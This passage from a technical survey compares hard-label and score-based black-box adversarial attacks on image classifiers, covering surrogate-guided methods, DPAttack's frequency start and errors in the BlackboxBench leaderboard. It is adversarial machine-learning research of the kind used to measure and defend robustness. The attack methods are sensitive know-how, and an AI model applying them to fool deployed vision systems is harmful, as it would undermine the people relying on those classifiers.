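$$a+b = \lambda\,\frac{a}{\lambda} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{b}{1-\lambda}.$$

Convexity would then give g(a+b) ≤ λg(a) + (1 − λ)g(b) for every such λ, so g(a+b) could not exceed the smaller of g(a) and g(b). But a is the sum of a+b and −b, so by the same argument g(a) could not exceed g(a+b). All the distances would therefore have to be equal, which happens only when the boundary is a sphere centred on the image and no direction is better than another. For the same reason, g is not convex near any point where it is smooth and has a nonzero gradient. If the boundary is flat, restricting θ to a suitable flat slice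 of the space can make g convex, but the boundaries of real classifiers are curved.

The case for momentum therefore rests on experiments. These are mean ℓ2 distortions on 1,000 ImageNet images, with no surrogate model and no subspace:

| Network and goal | Queries | Sign-OPT | ARS-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 10,000 | 8.79 | 9.30 |
| Swin Transformer, untargeted | 10,000 | 9.90 | 7.21 |
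| CLIP, untargeted | 10,000 | 35.71 | 24.02 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 20,000 | 16.28 | 12.69 |
| Swin Transformer, targeted | 20,000 | 19.95 | 6.96 |

ARS-OPT did worse than Sign-OPT in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 from 4,000 queries onwards. Its largest gain came in targeted attacks on Swin Transformer, where Sign-OPT had nearly stalled. Xu and colleagues suggest that the look-ahead makes the attack less likely to get stuck in local minima. If so, the benefit comes from exactly the kind of obstacle that a convex function does not have. (PARS-OPT adds gradients from surrogate models to the same scheme.)

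### Starting from the image's own frequencies

RayS and ADBA both start by brightening every pixel, which is a poor direction for most images. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, first posted in January 2026, presents DPAttack, which starts from a different direction and also changes how the search divides the image.

DPAttack constructs its starting direction without any queries. It cuts the image into small blocks, splits each into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, and measures how much each frequency varies from block to block. It then draws random noise with the same variances, converts the noise back into pixels and keeps only the signs. On ResNet-50, the median ℓ∞ distance to the boundary along this direction was 0.069, compared with 0.34 for ADBA's starting direction and 0.53 for RayS's. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, the starting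 direction alone nearly succeeds on many images.

The start is based on the idea that classifiers are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in natural images. The evidence for this is mixed. For brightness, the channel the tested models were most sensitive to, the correlation between sensitivity and variance was 0.81 on the transformer ViT-B-32 but 0.03 on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 shows a strong correlation only in the two colour channels. The start still works well on ResNet-50, perhaps because almost any blocky, low-frequency pattern does. A start made from random coloured squares had a median distance of 0.083.

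The search that follows, pattern-driven optimisation, groups neighbouring values with the same sign in the starting direction into runs and flips each run as a whole. With blocks of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, a 224-pixel image has about 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 runs instead of 150,528 values. Like ADBA, DPAttack tests flips in pairs, but it also stores a direction that won alone and compares it with later winners, to address the case in which ADBA switches to a worse direction.

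The theorems are conditional, and some of the conditions contain much of the conclusion:

- The starting direction agrees with the true gradient's signs more often than chance if the frequency variances match the model's sensitivities closely enough. The correlation on ResNet-50 shows that this can fail for a whole channel.
- The pattern-driven search is at least as good as halving blocks, after any number of queries, if the gradient's signs form coherent patches and the start already agrees with them slightly.
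- Recovering all the signs takes fewer queries than with halved blocks if each coherent patch of the gradient overlaps fewer than log₂(d/|B|) runs on average, where |B| is the number of values in the patch.
- RayS itself approaches the gradient's signs, with an accuracy that depends on how evenly the gradient is spread. If the average derivative is a tenth of the largest, the bound guarantees only 55% correct signs, even when every block choice is perfect.

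The paper's own measurements cast doubt on the assumption of coherent patches. Among the largest 2% of derivatives, patches of equal sign were only about one value long in convolutional networks and about two in transformers. A search that flips whole runs cannot recover signs that alternate inside a run. It can get most signs right, which is often enough to fool the classifier, but this falls short of the full recovery in the theorem.

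The advantage is largest at very small budgets. The table gives success rates on 200 ImageNet images, for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05:

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, one block size | DPAttack, block size chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 0% | 37.0% | – |
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
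| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing the block size for each image takes about 15 queries, so that version cannot run at a budget of 10. The single-block-size column uses the size with the best average success rate across budgets, which gives it a slight advantage over an attacker who has to guess. HopSkipJump's success rate in the same experiment fell from 20.0% at 300 queries to 16.5% at 400, so results can vary by several points between runs, and small gaps in the table mean little. DPAttack's 32.5-point lead over ADBA at 50 queries is far larger than that variation, but its 4-point lead at 1,000 queries amounts to eight images.

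An ablation on ViT with 500 queries tested the frequency start and the pattern-driven search separately and together. With ADBA's search, the frequency start succeeded on 75.5% of images, the same as a start with every entry at +1. Pattern-driven search from the all-ones start also succeeded on 75.5%, since that start has no pattern to follow. Combining the frequency start with pattern-driven search raised success to 85.5%. The frequency start alone therefore helps mainly when the budget is a few dozen queries, and at larger budgets it helps by giving the search a pattern to follow.

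## What a surrogate model saves

DPAttack gets its starting direction from the image alone. A surrogate model is often a better source, because an adversarial example made for one network frequently fools another, even one with a different architecture. The attacker can compute any number of the surrogate's gradients without querying the target.

The simplest way to use a surrogate is a transfer attack, which runs a gradient attack on the surrogate and submits the result to the target model. Yin, Zhang and colleagues did this on ImageNet in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023), with a ResNet-50 surrogate and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Their PGD examples fooled a wide ResNet 36.6% of the time but Inception-v3 only 15.7% of the time. When the transferred example fails, the attacker needs to query the target, and the surrogate can still help by supplying a starting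 point, a direction to test, or a learned distribution of perturbations.

### Surrogates in score-based attacks

PRGF, which Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, introduced, estimates the target's gradient from score differences along random directions, much as NES does. (This is a different Cheng from the one behind OPT.) Let v be the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and let α be its cosine with the target's gradient. PRGF tilts every random direction towards v:

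$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to v. At λ = 1 every direction is v itself, and when λ is 0 the attack avoids v entirely. The paper derives the best λ from α, the number of directions q and the dimension d. For Inception-v3 and q = 50, it is 0 if α is below about 0.002 and 1 if α is above about 0.019. In the second case, PRGF skips the 50 queries and steps along the surrogate's gradient.

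A cosine of 0.019 is weak alignment, at an angle of almost 89 degrees, but 50 score differences alone give a cosine of only about 0.014.

PRGF also has to estimate α. It uses one extra query to find the slope along v and ten random directions to approximate the gradient's length, and it reuses that length for ten steps.

The table gives the average number of queries over successful untargeted ℓ2 attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-152 surrogate, a limit of 10,000 queries and ε = √(0.001·d). Every success rate is at least 97.7%, so the averages are comparable.

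| Target | No surrogate | Surrogate | Subspace only | Surrogate and subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

The surrogate saves 61% of the queries on ResNet-50, its smaller relative, and 43% on Inception-v3. If the attack already searches a low-resolution subspace, the savings fall to 46% and 29%, so the two kinds of prior knowledge partly overlap. With the weight λ fixed at 0.5, the saving on Inception-v3 is only 15%. The surrogate's gradient is most useful in the first steps and agrees less with the target's as the attack goes on.

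Subspace Attack, also from 2019, takes its search directions from the gradients of a few surrogates instead of mixing one gradient with random vectors. It therefore depends more on those surrogates being similar to the target.

MCG, the method of Yin and colleagues, uses only the surrogate to train a generator that takes an image and random noise and outputs a perturbation. During the attack, MCG adjusts the surrogate's last three layers to match the scores the target has returned so far, then tunes the generator on the adjusted surrogate. The generator's perturbation becomes the starting point for an existing attack such as Square Attack.

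On four CIFAR-10 networks, MCG cut Square Attack's average query count by 82% to 83% in untargeted attacks, for example from 227 to 40. The median fell to 1 on all four, so at least half the images needed no search. The reduction was smaller on ImageNet, where the average on Inception-v3 fell from 211 to 124 in untargeted attacks and from 1,789 to 1,455 in targeted ones. The generator had trained on the same ten ImageNet classes that the test images came from, which makes the generator's task easier than covering all 1,000.

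The number of queries MCG needs for an image also depends on how many images it has already attacked, because its surrogate learns from earlier attacks. An average over 1,000 images may understate the number needed by an attacker who has only one.

### Surrogates when only the label comes back

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) introduces the Biased Boundary Attack, which keeps the Boundary Attack's random walk but favours samples with smooth, low-frequency noise, in selected regions of the image and in directions closer to the surrogate's gradient. The surrogate accounts for only part of the gain. In an untargeted test of pure random guessing with 1,000 queries per image, just switching to smooth patterns cut the distance by 63%.

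*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) presents SQBA, which combines the surrogate's gradient with HopSkipJump's label-based gradient estimate. CISA (2023) uses the surrogate to find an adversarial example, then shrinks the perturbation by random sampling, with the noise adapted to each pixel. Ma and colleagues point out that both attacks set the surrogate's weight by hand, which is a problem when the surrogate's gradient is wrong. Park and colleagues acknowledge that SQBA performs worse when the surrogate's and target's gradients disagree.

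Prior-OPT, Ma and colleagues' own attack, measures how much the surrogate's gradient is worth at each step. It builds on Sign-OPT and minimises the ray distance g(θ). One estimate takes four steps:

1. Find the boundary along θ on the surrogate and differentiate the surrogate's margin there with respect to θ. The result is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's own ray distance, and it takes no queries to the target.
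2. Draw q − 1 random vectors and make all q vectors perpendicular to one another. Call the surrogate's direction p and the random ones $u_i$.
3. Get one sign for each $u_i$ with one query, add up the signed vectors and scale the sum to length 1. Call it $\bar v$.
4. Run a boundary search slightly towards p and another slightly towards $\bar v$, and weight each by its measured slope:

$$\hat g = \frac{g(\theta+\sigma p)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p + \frac{g(\theta+\sigma \bar v)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,\bar v.$$

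Here σ is a small step. A surrogate direction with no slope gets a weight near zero, and one that points the wrong way gets a weight of the opposite sign. If α is now the cosine between p and the true gradient of g, the expected squared cosine of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \alpha^2 + \frac{1-\alpha^2}{d-1}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-2)+1\right).$$

The second term is almost the same as Sign-OPT's whole accuracy, so the surrogate's α² comes on top of it. Prior-Sign-OPT, a simpler variant, gives the surrogate only a sign, like any random vector. These are the typical cosines that the formulas give for a 224-pixel image and q = 200:

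| Surrogate's cosine α | Sign-OPT, no surrogate | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.03 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.104 |
| 0.3 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 1 |

Without a surrogate, reaching a cosine of 0.1 takes about 2,400 signs. If the surrogate's cosine α is 0.1, Prior-OPT reaches the same value with 199 signs and two boundary searches, or roughly 233 queries. The searches take 17 queries each, and those 34 queries could instead provide 34 more signs, so the surrogate helps only if α exceeds about 0.012. Prior-Sign-OPT gains little from a good surrogate because one correct vector has little effect among 199 nearly random ones.

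Ma and colleagues found that the benefit of a surrogate depends heavily on how closely it matches the target model. They measured mean ℓ2 distortion over 1,000 images in untargeted attacks. They used Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate for the closely related Inception-v4, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate for the vision transformer ViT.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 1,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | ViT, 1,000 | ViT, 10,000 |
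|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, no surrogate | 86.7 | 8.8 | 51.1 | 4.6 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 38.8 | 14.2 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| SQBA | 26.1 | 7.4 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Prior-OPT | 49.3 | 4.0 | 42.8 | 5.2 |
| Prior-OPT, started with PGD on the surrogate | 22.9 | 4.5 | 29.1 | 5.0 |

On Inception-v4, starting Prior-OPT from the surrogate's own adversarial direction more than halves its distortion at 1,000 queries but makes it slightly higher at 10,000. On ViT, every attack with a surrogate has lower distortion than plain Sign-OPT early on but higher distortion at 10,000 queries. Adding a second surrogate, the transformer-based ConViT, lowers Prior-OPT's distortion to 3.6.

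The same thing happens on Swin Transformer. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT has a mean distortion of 9.9 and Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 surrogate has 9.6. Adding ConViT as a second surrogate lowers it to 4.9, and using five surrogates lowers it to 2.6. When the target is ResNet-101, the ResNet-50 surrogate alone cuts the distortion from 4.8 to 2.2, and using five surrogates lowers it only to 1.6.

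### The saving in queries

Xu and colleagues give the cleanest measurement because they ran the same momentum attack with and without surrogates. ARS-OPT uses no surrogates, and PARS-OPT adds one or two through Prior-OPT's estimator. The surrogates for Inception-v4 are Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception, and the subspace has 3 × 56 × 56 dimensions. The table shows mean ℓ2 distortion.

| Inception-v4 | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
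|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 46.60 | 9.30 | 65.53 | 24.02 | 12.69 |
| One surrogate | 14.02 | 3.82 | 49.37 | 19.94 | 13.67 |
| Two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 17.23 | 12.32 |
| No surrogate, subspace | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 15.37 | 7.38 |
| One surrogate, subspace | 19.55 | 3.54 | 55.18 | 15.02 | 7.84 |
| Two surrogates, subspace | 20.52 | 3.45 | 55.28 | 15.31 | 8.33 |

An untargeted attack with two surrogates reaches about the same distortion in 2,000 queries as the attack without them reaches in 10,000, almost a fivefold reduction. Subspace search without any surrogate gives much of the same benefit, however. After 10,000 queries, its distortion is 3.92, against 3.82 for one surrogate without the subspace. The surrogate's advantage is clear when the query budget is small.

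A surrogate helps less in targeted attacks. Two surrogates save about half the queries up to 8,000: the guided attack reaches 28.2 after 4,000 queries, while the plain attack reaches 28.8 after 8,000. By 20,000 queries the advantage is nearly gone, and a single surrogate is slightly worse than none. Subspace search without a surrogate does best at that point. It also does best on Swin Transformer, reaching 3.79 after 20,000 queries, compared with 6.90 for two surrogates without the subspace.

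One likely reason is that models differ more in where a particular class lies than in where the correct class ends. A ray that reaches the target class on the target model may never reach it on the surrogate, so Ma and colleagues have to pick a different class for the surrogate, and the surrogate's gradient then points towards the wrong boundary. Targeted transfer attacks have the same difficulty. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) cites success rates of up to 87.9% for one untargeted transfer method on some models and about 20% at best for its targeted version.

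Surrogates raised success rates most on CLIP. With 10,000 queries and the √(0.001·d) threshold, ARS-OPT succeeded on 30.7% of images. A ResNet-50 surrogate raised this to 65.8%, ConViT to 69.1%, and the two together to 78.8%.

### Extra information, not extra efficiency

A surrogate trained on the target's own training set gives the attacker a good deal of information about the target before the first query. In the Inception-v4 experiments, the surrogates and the target all learned the same 1,000 classes from ImageNet. Query counts for attacks that use these surrogates measure how many queries an attacker needs when they already have a similar model, not how much an attacker can learn from labels. Ranking PARS-OPT above HopSkipJump on query counts mixes the two. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark does the same, with MCG leading the score-based attacks and CISA leading the hard-label attacks.

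Anyone can download ImageNet models, so leaving them out would underestimate a real attacker of an ImageNet classifier. But a company's own product may use private data and its own list of classes. Yin and colleagues tested a closer case, with surrogates trained on CIFAR-10 and targets trained on CIFAR-100, whose classes don't overlap. MCG still cut Square Attack's average query count by 38% to 57%, for example from 104 to 48 on ResNet-18. This is well below the 82% to 83% saved with shared training data. The two datasets also contain similar small photographs, so a medical or industrial classifier would be a harder test.

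The gains on CLIP also suggest that identical training data is not essential.

Subspace search also relies on prior knowledge, since it assumes that useful perturbations are smooth, but that assumption concerns images in general and requires no trained model. A fair comparison would either put surrogate methods in a separate table or give every attack the same surrogate. At a minimum, the baseline should be allowed to submit a transferred example first. Yin and colleagues combined a method designed for transfer with MCG's generator and, without feedback from the target, fooled VGG-16 on 80% of images and Inception-v3 on 50.7%. A query-based attack that starts from the clean image misses all of these one-query successes.

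### Whether the queries do anything

Some attacks rely on surrogates so heavily that they query the target only a few times. BASES, the attack in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, crafts a perturbation against a weighted average of 20 surrogates, submits the perturbed image to the target, adjusts the weights according to the response and repeats. The paper reports successful targeted attacks after three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than earlier methods.

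*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS benchmark, tested whether such results hold with other surrogates. It compared 15 attacks across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some settings use surrogates from the same architecture family as the target, some use surrogates from different families, and some use targets trained to resist attack. The published attacks it examined, including Subspace Attack and BASES, had used anywhere from 3 to 20 surrogates in their original papers, so their query counts were not comparable.

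Brau and colleagues found that success depended mostly on which surrogates the attacker had. Attacks transferred well from surrogates in the target's own family, but success fell sharply with surrogates from other families. With mismatched surrogates, the published methods did worse than a baseline that weights every surrogate equally. Using the target's answers to refine the attack never beat this baseline. Querying only to check whether an attempt had worked, without changing any weights, did better than the refinement methods.

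For attacks like BASES, then, a low query count mostly reflects how similar the surrogates are to the target. The result doesn't carry over directly to PRGF or Prior-OPT, which use hundreds or thousands of queries to estimate a gradient and are not among the query-based methods that Brau and colleagues list. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of untargeted queries from 2,000 to 10,000 with the same two surrogates cut the mean distortion on Inception-v4 from 9.91 to 3.05.

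## Comparing the three settings at the same perturbation size

Researchers who introduce an attack choose their own networks, budgets and settings, and these choices may explain most of the gap between two papers' query counts. A benchmark removes some of these differences by running many attacks on the same networks with the same ε. Dong and colleagues did this in 2020 with 15 attacks and 16 models, covering every kind of access from gradients to labels alone. BlackboxBench, which Zheng and colleagues first posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, covers far more query-based attacks.

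### What BlackboxBench ran

Zheng and colleagues implemented 13 hard-label and 16 score-based attacks, all from 2017 to 2023. Their comparison does not include later attacks such as ADBA, Prior-OPT and DACES, the evolutionary attack in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*. They tested on all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set and 1,000 images from ImageNet, one per class. They allowed up to 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted attacks, because most targeted attacks would not succeed on a single image at the lower limit.

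The ℓ∞ budget is 0.03 on both datasets. The ℓ2 budget is 3 on ImageNet, but the hyperparameter tables by Zheng and colleagues list 1 for CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 results fit 1 much better than 3. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the Boundary Attack had a median ℓ2 distortion of 2.78 on a CIFAR-10 network after 1,000 queries, so at ε = 3 it should succeed on more than half the images. Its success rate in BlackboxBench is 5% after 10,000 queries. A budget of 1 is stricter than the √(0.001·d) rule, which allows 1.75 on CIFAR-10.

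The paper plots its ImageNet results, while the online leaderboard gives exact counts for CIFAR-10. Readers can infer each leaderboard table's setting from its contents, because SignHunter and RayS appear only in ℓ∞ tables, SimBA and Triangle Attack appear only in ℓ2 tables, and averages above 10,000 can occur only under the targeted cap.

### Untargeted attacks

The next table compares untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 at ε = 0.03. The last column counts each failed attack as 10,000 queries. PPBA is a random search over low-frequency patterns, and SignFlip shrinks a perturbation while randomly flipping some of its signs.

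| Attack | What it sees | ASR | AQN, successes only | MQN | Average with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Gradients | 100% | 100 forward and 100 backward passes | – | – |
| PPBA | Scores | 99.1% | 65 | 16 | about 150 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 98.6% | 79 | 26 | about 220 |
| NES | Scores | 99.8% | 395 | 190 | about 410 |
| SignFlip | Labels | 100% | 203 | 120 | about 200 |
| RayS | Labels | 100% | 512 | 339 | about 510 |
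| HopSkipJump | Labels | 91% | 1,906 | 1,025 | about 2,630 |
| MCG | Scores and a surrogate | 100% | 38 | 1 | about 40 |
| CISA | Labels and a surrogate | 100% | 1,033 | 467 | about 1,030 |

The gradient row comes from the leaderboard's transfer experiments. Where the surrogate and the target are both ResNet-50, the attacker in effect has the target's gradients, and I-FGSM (another name for BIM) succeeded on every image. The pass count was set in advance, so it is a poor measure of how many passes the attack needed. The sample ImageNet configuration in the BlackboxBench code runs 100 iterations at ε = 0.03 and does not stop when the label changes. Each step moves a pixel value by 1/255, so eight steps can reach the edge of the budget. The supplement to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong et al., 2020) uses 20 iterations, or 40 passes, per ε for its gradient attacks. The transfer experiments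 also used a different ResNet-50 from the query-based attacks, with slightly higher accuracy (95.3% against 93.7%).

Square Attack's median of 26 queries is below even 40 passes. At this perturbation size, an undefended CIFAR-10 network is so easy to fool that a few large random changes are often enough. A gradient attack that stopped at its first success would also need only a few steps, so the comparison doesn't show that scores are more useful than gradients.

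Among the attacks without a surrogate, hard-label attacks need about three times as many queries as score-based attacks if SignFlip is compared with PPBA. On the median image they need seven or eight times as many. When failures are included, SignFlip and Square Attack have about the same average, but only because Square Attack failed on 1.4% of the images and each failure adds 10,000 queries. SignFlip's count is the least trustworthy in the table, because its medians are identical across networks, which suggests that the benchmark counted steps instead of queries.

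RayS is a more reliable basis for comparison. It needs 6.5 times as many queries as Square Attack here, close to the 7.9-fold difference between the average query counts in the two attacks' own papers for an ImageNet ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05.

In the ℓ2 norm, at ε = 1, the gap between the best attacks is much smaller:

| Attack | What it sees | ASR | AQN, successes only | MQN | Average with failures |
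|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPBA | Scores | 99.1% | 323 | 122 | about 410 |
| SimBA | Scores | 98.9% | 427 | 185 | about 530 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 98.2% | 586 | 185 | about 760 |
| NES | Scores | 98.8% | 685 | 345 | about 800 |
| Triangle Attack | Labels | 100% | 487 | 225 | about 490 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 90% | 2,692 | 1,557 | about 3,420 |
| PRGF | Scores and a surrogate | 99.5% | 412 | 232 | about 460 |
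| CISA | Labels and a surrogate | 100% | 256 | 124 | about 260 |

Triangle Attack needs 1.5 times as many queries as PPBA, but fewer than Square Attack. CISA, which uses only labels, has the lowest average query count of all. Since labels can't give an attacker more information than scores, this points to a weakness of existing score-based attacks in the ℓ2 norm, where they can't gain as much by jumping between corners of the allowed region.

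### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks have ten times the query cap, and the last column now counts each failure as 100,000 queries. These are the ℓ∞ results at ε = 0.03:

| Attack | What it sees | ASR | AQN, successes only | MQN | Average with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPBA | Scores | 100% | 490 | 267 | about 490 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 100% | 605 | 389 | about 605 |
| NES | Scores | 97.8% | 2,436 | 1,365 | about 4,580 |
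| RayS | Labels | 100% | 1,982 | 1,254 | about 1,980 |
| SignFlip | Labels | 100% | 2,083 | 1,298 | about 2,080 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 88% | 3,890 | 3,209 | about 15,400 |
| MCG with Square Attack | Scores and a surrogate | 100% | 158 | 64 | about 160 |
| CISA | Labels and a surrogate | 100% | 1,866 | 1,244 | about 1,870 |

Query counts are easiest to compare here because the leading attacks succeeded on every image. RayS needs about four times as many queries as PPBA and a little over three times as many as Square Attack. CISA uses a surrogate but needs only slightly fewer queries than RayS, while MCG's surrogate reduces Square Attack's query count by almost three quarters. However, Chen and Gu designed RayS only for untargeted attacks, so the benchmark must have run a modified version.

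The hardest setting is the targeted ℓ2 attack at ε = 1, where no attack in the table broke more than 93% of the images:

| Attack | What it sees | ASR | AQN, successes only | MQN | Average with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPBA | Scores | 92.8% | 2,076 | 711 | about 9,100 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 91.8% | 3,123 | 992 | about 11,100 |
| NES | Scores | 89.9% | 2,989 | 1,236 | about 12,800 |
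| Triangle Attack | Labels | 92% | 4,268 | 2,780 | about 11,900 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 74% | 21,346 | 17,636 | about 41,800 |
| CISA | Labels and a surrogate | 92% | 3,876 | 2,544 | about 11,600 |

Failures account for most of the last column, which makes the attacks look more similar than they are. PPBA, Square Attack and Triangle Attack have success rates within one percentage point of one another, so their averages over successes give a better comparison. On those averages, Triangle Attack needs about twice as many queries as PPBA and 1.4 times as many as Square Attack.

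### How large the gap is

The ratios below are the label-only attack's query count divided by the score-based attack's. The left half compares PPBA with the label-only attack that has the lowest average in each setting, excluding attacks that use surrogate models. The right half compares two common baselines, HopSkipJump and Square Attack. All counts include only successful attacks.

| Setting | Best label-only attack | Against PPBA, mean | Against PPBA, median | HopSkipJump against Square Attack, mean | HopSkipJump against Square Attack, median |
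|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted ℓ∞ | SignFlip | 3.1 | 7.5 | 24 | 39 |
| Untargeted ℓ2 | Triangle Attack | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Targeted ℓ∞ | RayS | 4.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Targeted ℓ2 | Triangle Attack | 2.1 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 18 |

The strongest hard-label attacks need between 1.5 and 4 times as many queries on average as the strongest score-based attacks. The estimate for a single gradient step, 1.7 to 2 times as many queries for the same accuracy, falls within that range. The larger gaps are in the ℓ∞ norm, which suits score-based attacks better. Both kinds of attack need several times more queries when they are targeted, but there is no sign that the gap between them is generally wider.

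The baseline ratios are much larger, and if anything, HopSkipJump's failures make them too small. A paper that compares a new score-based attack with HopSkipJump will therefore report a gap that is due more to HopSkipJump being an older attack than to its lack of access to scores.

A good label-only attack now needs roughly as many queries as NES, the 2018 score-based attack. SignFlip averages 203 queries against 395 for NES in the untargeted ℓ∞ setting, Triangle Attack 487 against 685 in the untargeted ℓ2 setting, and RayS 1,982 against 2,436 in the targeted ℓ∞ setting. In the targeted ℓ2 setting, NES averages 2,989 queries on successful attacks against 4,268 for the label-only attack, but NES fails slightly more often, and the averages that include failures are close. If the SignFlip figure is wrong, NES also leads in the untargeted ℓ∞ setting, by a small margin over RayS. Label-only attacks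 match the better score-based attacks of 2019 and 2020 only in the ℓ2 norm.

All these ratios come from one perturbation size. Zheng and colleagues also ran the score-based attacks at ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. At 1/255, the best of them, MCG, broke only 31% of the images. At 32/255, NES broke 79% and every other attack broke all of them. Zheng and colleagues did not repeat this test for hard-label attacks, so the benchmark can't show whether the gap widens or narrows as ε shrinks.

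### Errors in the leaderboard

Some leaderboard entries are certainly wrong. In the targeted ℓ2 table, the Evolutionary Attack averages 126,788 queries on DenseNet-121, although each run is capped at 100,000. Its averages on the other three undefended networks lie between 12,381 and 18,741, so the entry probably has an extra digit or a missing decimal point. GeoDA is listed as averaging 13,077 queries over its successful attacks on Inception-v3, but its success rate there is listed as 0. The median of whole query counts can end only in .0 or .5, yet the leaderboard lists medians of 1,124.3 for SimBA on one network and 11,097.8 for AdvFlow on another.

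Other entries look like copying errors. GeoDA has the same ResNet-50 results in the untargeted ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tables (1,381 queries on average, a median of 580 and 66% success), although its results on the other networks differ between the two. The same figures (12,381.3, 8,654 and 22%) also appear for Sign-OPT in the targeted ℓ∞ table and for the Evolutionary Attack in the targeted ℓ2 table.

The attack settings also raise doubts. Zheng and colleagues took each attack's settings from its original paper where they could and mostly reused them for every norm, goal and dataset. For two HopSkipJump variants, Nonlinear-BA and PSBA, they list a search space of 9,408 dimensions on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values. That is a sixteenth of the number of values in a 224-pixel ImageNet image, but it can't reduce the search space on CIFAR-10. The printed pseudocode for hard-label attacks stops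 at the first misclassified image that passes the acceptance check, but these attacks start from a misclassified image. The published query counts make sense only if the code stops when the distance falls to ε.

HopSkipJump also looks slower in BlackboxBench than in its own paper. Chen and colleagues reported a median ℓ2 distortion of 0.56 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet after 1,000 queries, so more than half of their images were within ε = 1 by then. In BlackboxBench, the median successful attack takes 1,557 queries. The networks differ, but the ratios in the right half of the table may still be too high.

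The paper's ranking doesn't fully agree with the leaderboard either. Zheng and colleagues name CISA the best hard-label attack in all four ImageNet settings, with the highest success rate and the lowest average query count. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, CISA has the lowest average in three settings, but in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks it needs 1,033 queries, against 203 for SignFlip and 512 for RayS. The dataset could explain this, but Zheng and colleagues also report that in the same setting on ImageNet, random-search attacks such as SignFlip and RayS need clearly fewer queries than attacks that estimate gradients, the group in which they place CISA. They also name Square Attack the best score-based random search, but on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, PPBA needs fewer queries in all four settings and succeeds at least as often.

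The ratios above exclude every row with visible errors, but a benchmark with this many errors can't reliably separate attacks with similar query counts. The fourfold difference between RayS and PPBA is probably real, but PPBA's lead of 14 queries over Square Attack could easily come from differences in settings.

### Images that resist every attack

Averages also don't show how much the number of queries varies between images. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the score-based NP-attack has a median of 24 queries in the untargeted ℓ∞ setting and an average of 312, so it uses most of its queries on a small share of the images.

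On ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues sorted 1,000 images by the number of queries they took in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ResNet-50. Every attack failed on some images, and others took a very large number of queries, whether the attacks used scores or only labels. To find out why, they drew the classifier's decision regions with dbViz, which colours each point on the plane through three images by its predicted class. The images that were hard to attack lay far from any boundary, while the easy ones lay close to one, often among small fragments of several classes.

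The pictures are weak evidence for this explanation, though it is plausible. A plane through three photographs contains only a few of the directions an attack can take, and most of the points it shows are much further from the original image than the budget allows. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 permits an ℓ2 distance of at most 11.6 on a 224-pixel image, but the boundary towards a random picture of another class can be 85 away. A direct test would compare each image's query count with the smallest distortion that a strong gradient attack finds for it.

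Hard images matter less when comparing whole attacks. Zheng and colleagues drew five different sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Their upper limit on the variance implies a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points in success rate and 158 queries in the average for untargeted attacks. A difference of 50 queries between two attacks on 1,000 images may therefore be due to chance, unless the attacks are compared image by image.

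### Networks that cost more queries

The network under attack also changes the gap between scores and labels. These are average query counts over successful untargeted ℓ∞ attacks in the CIFAR-10 leaderboard:

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
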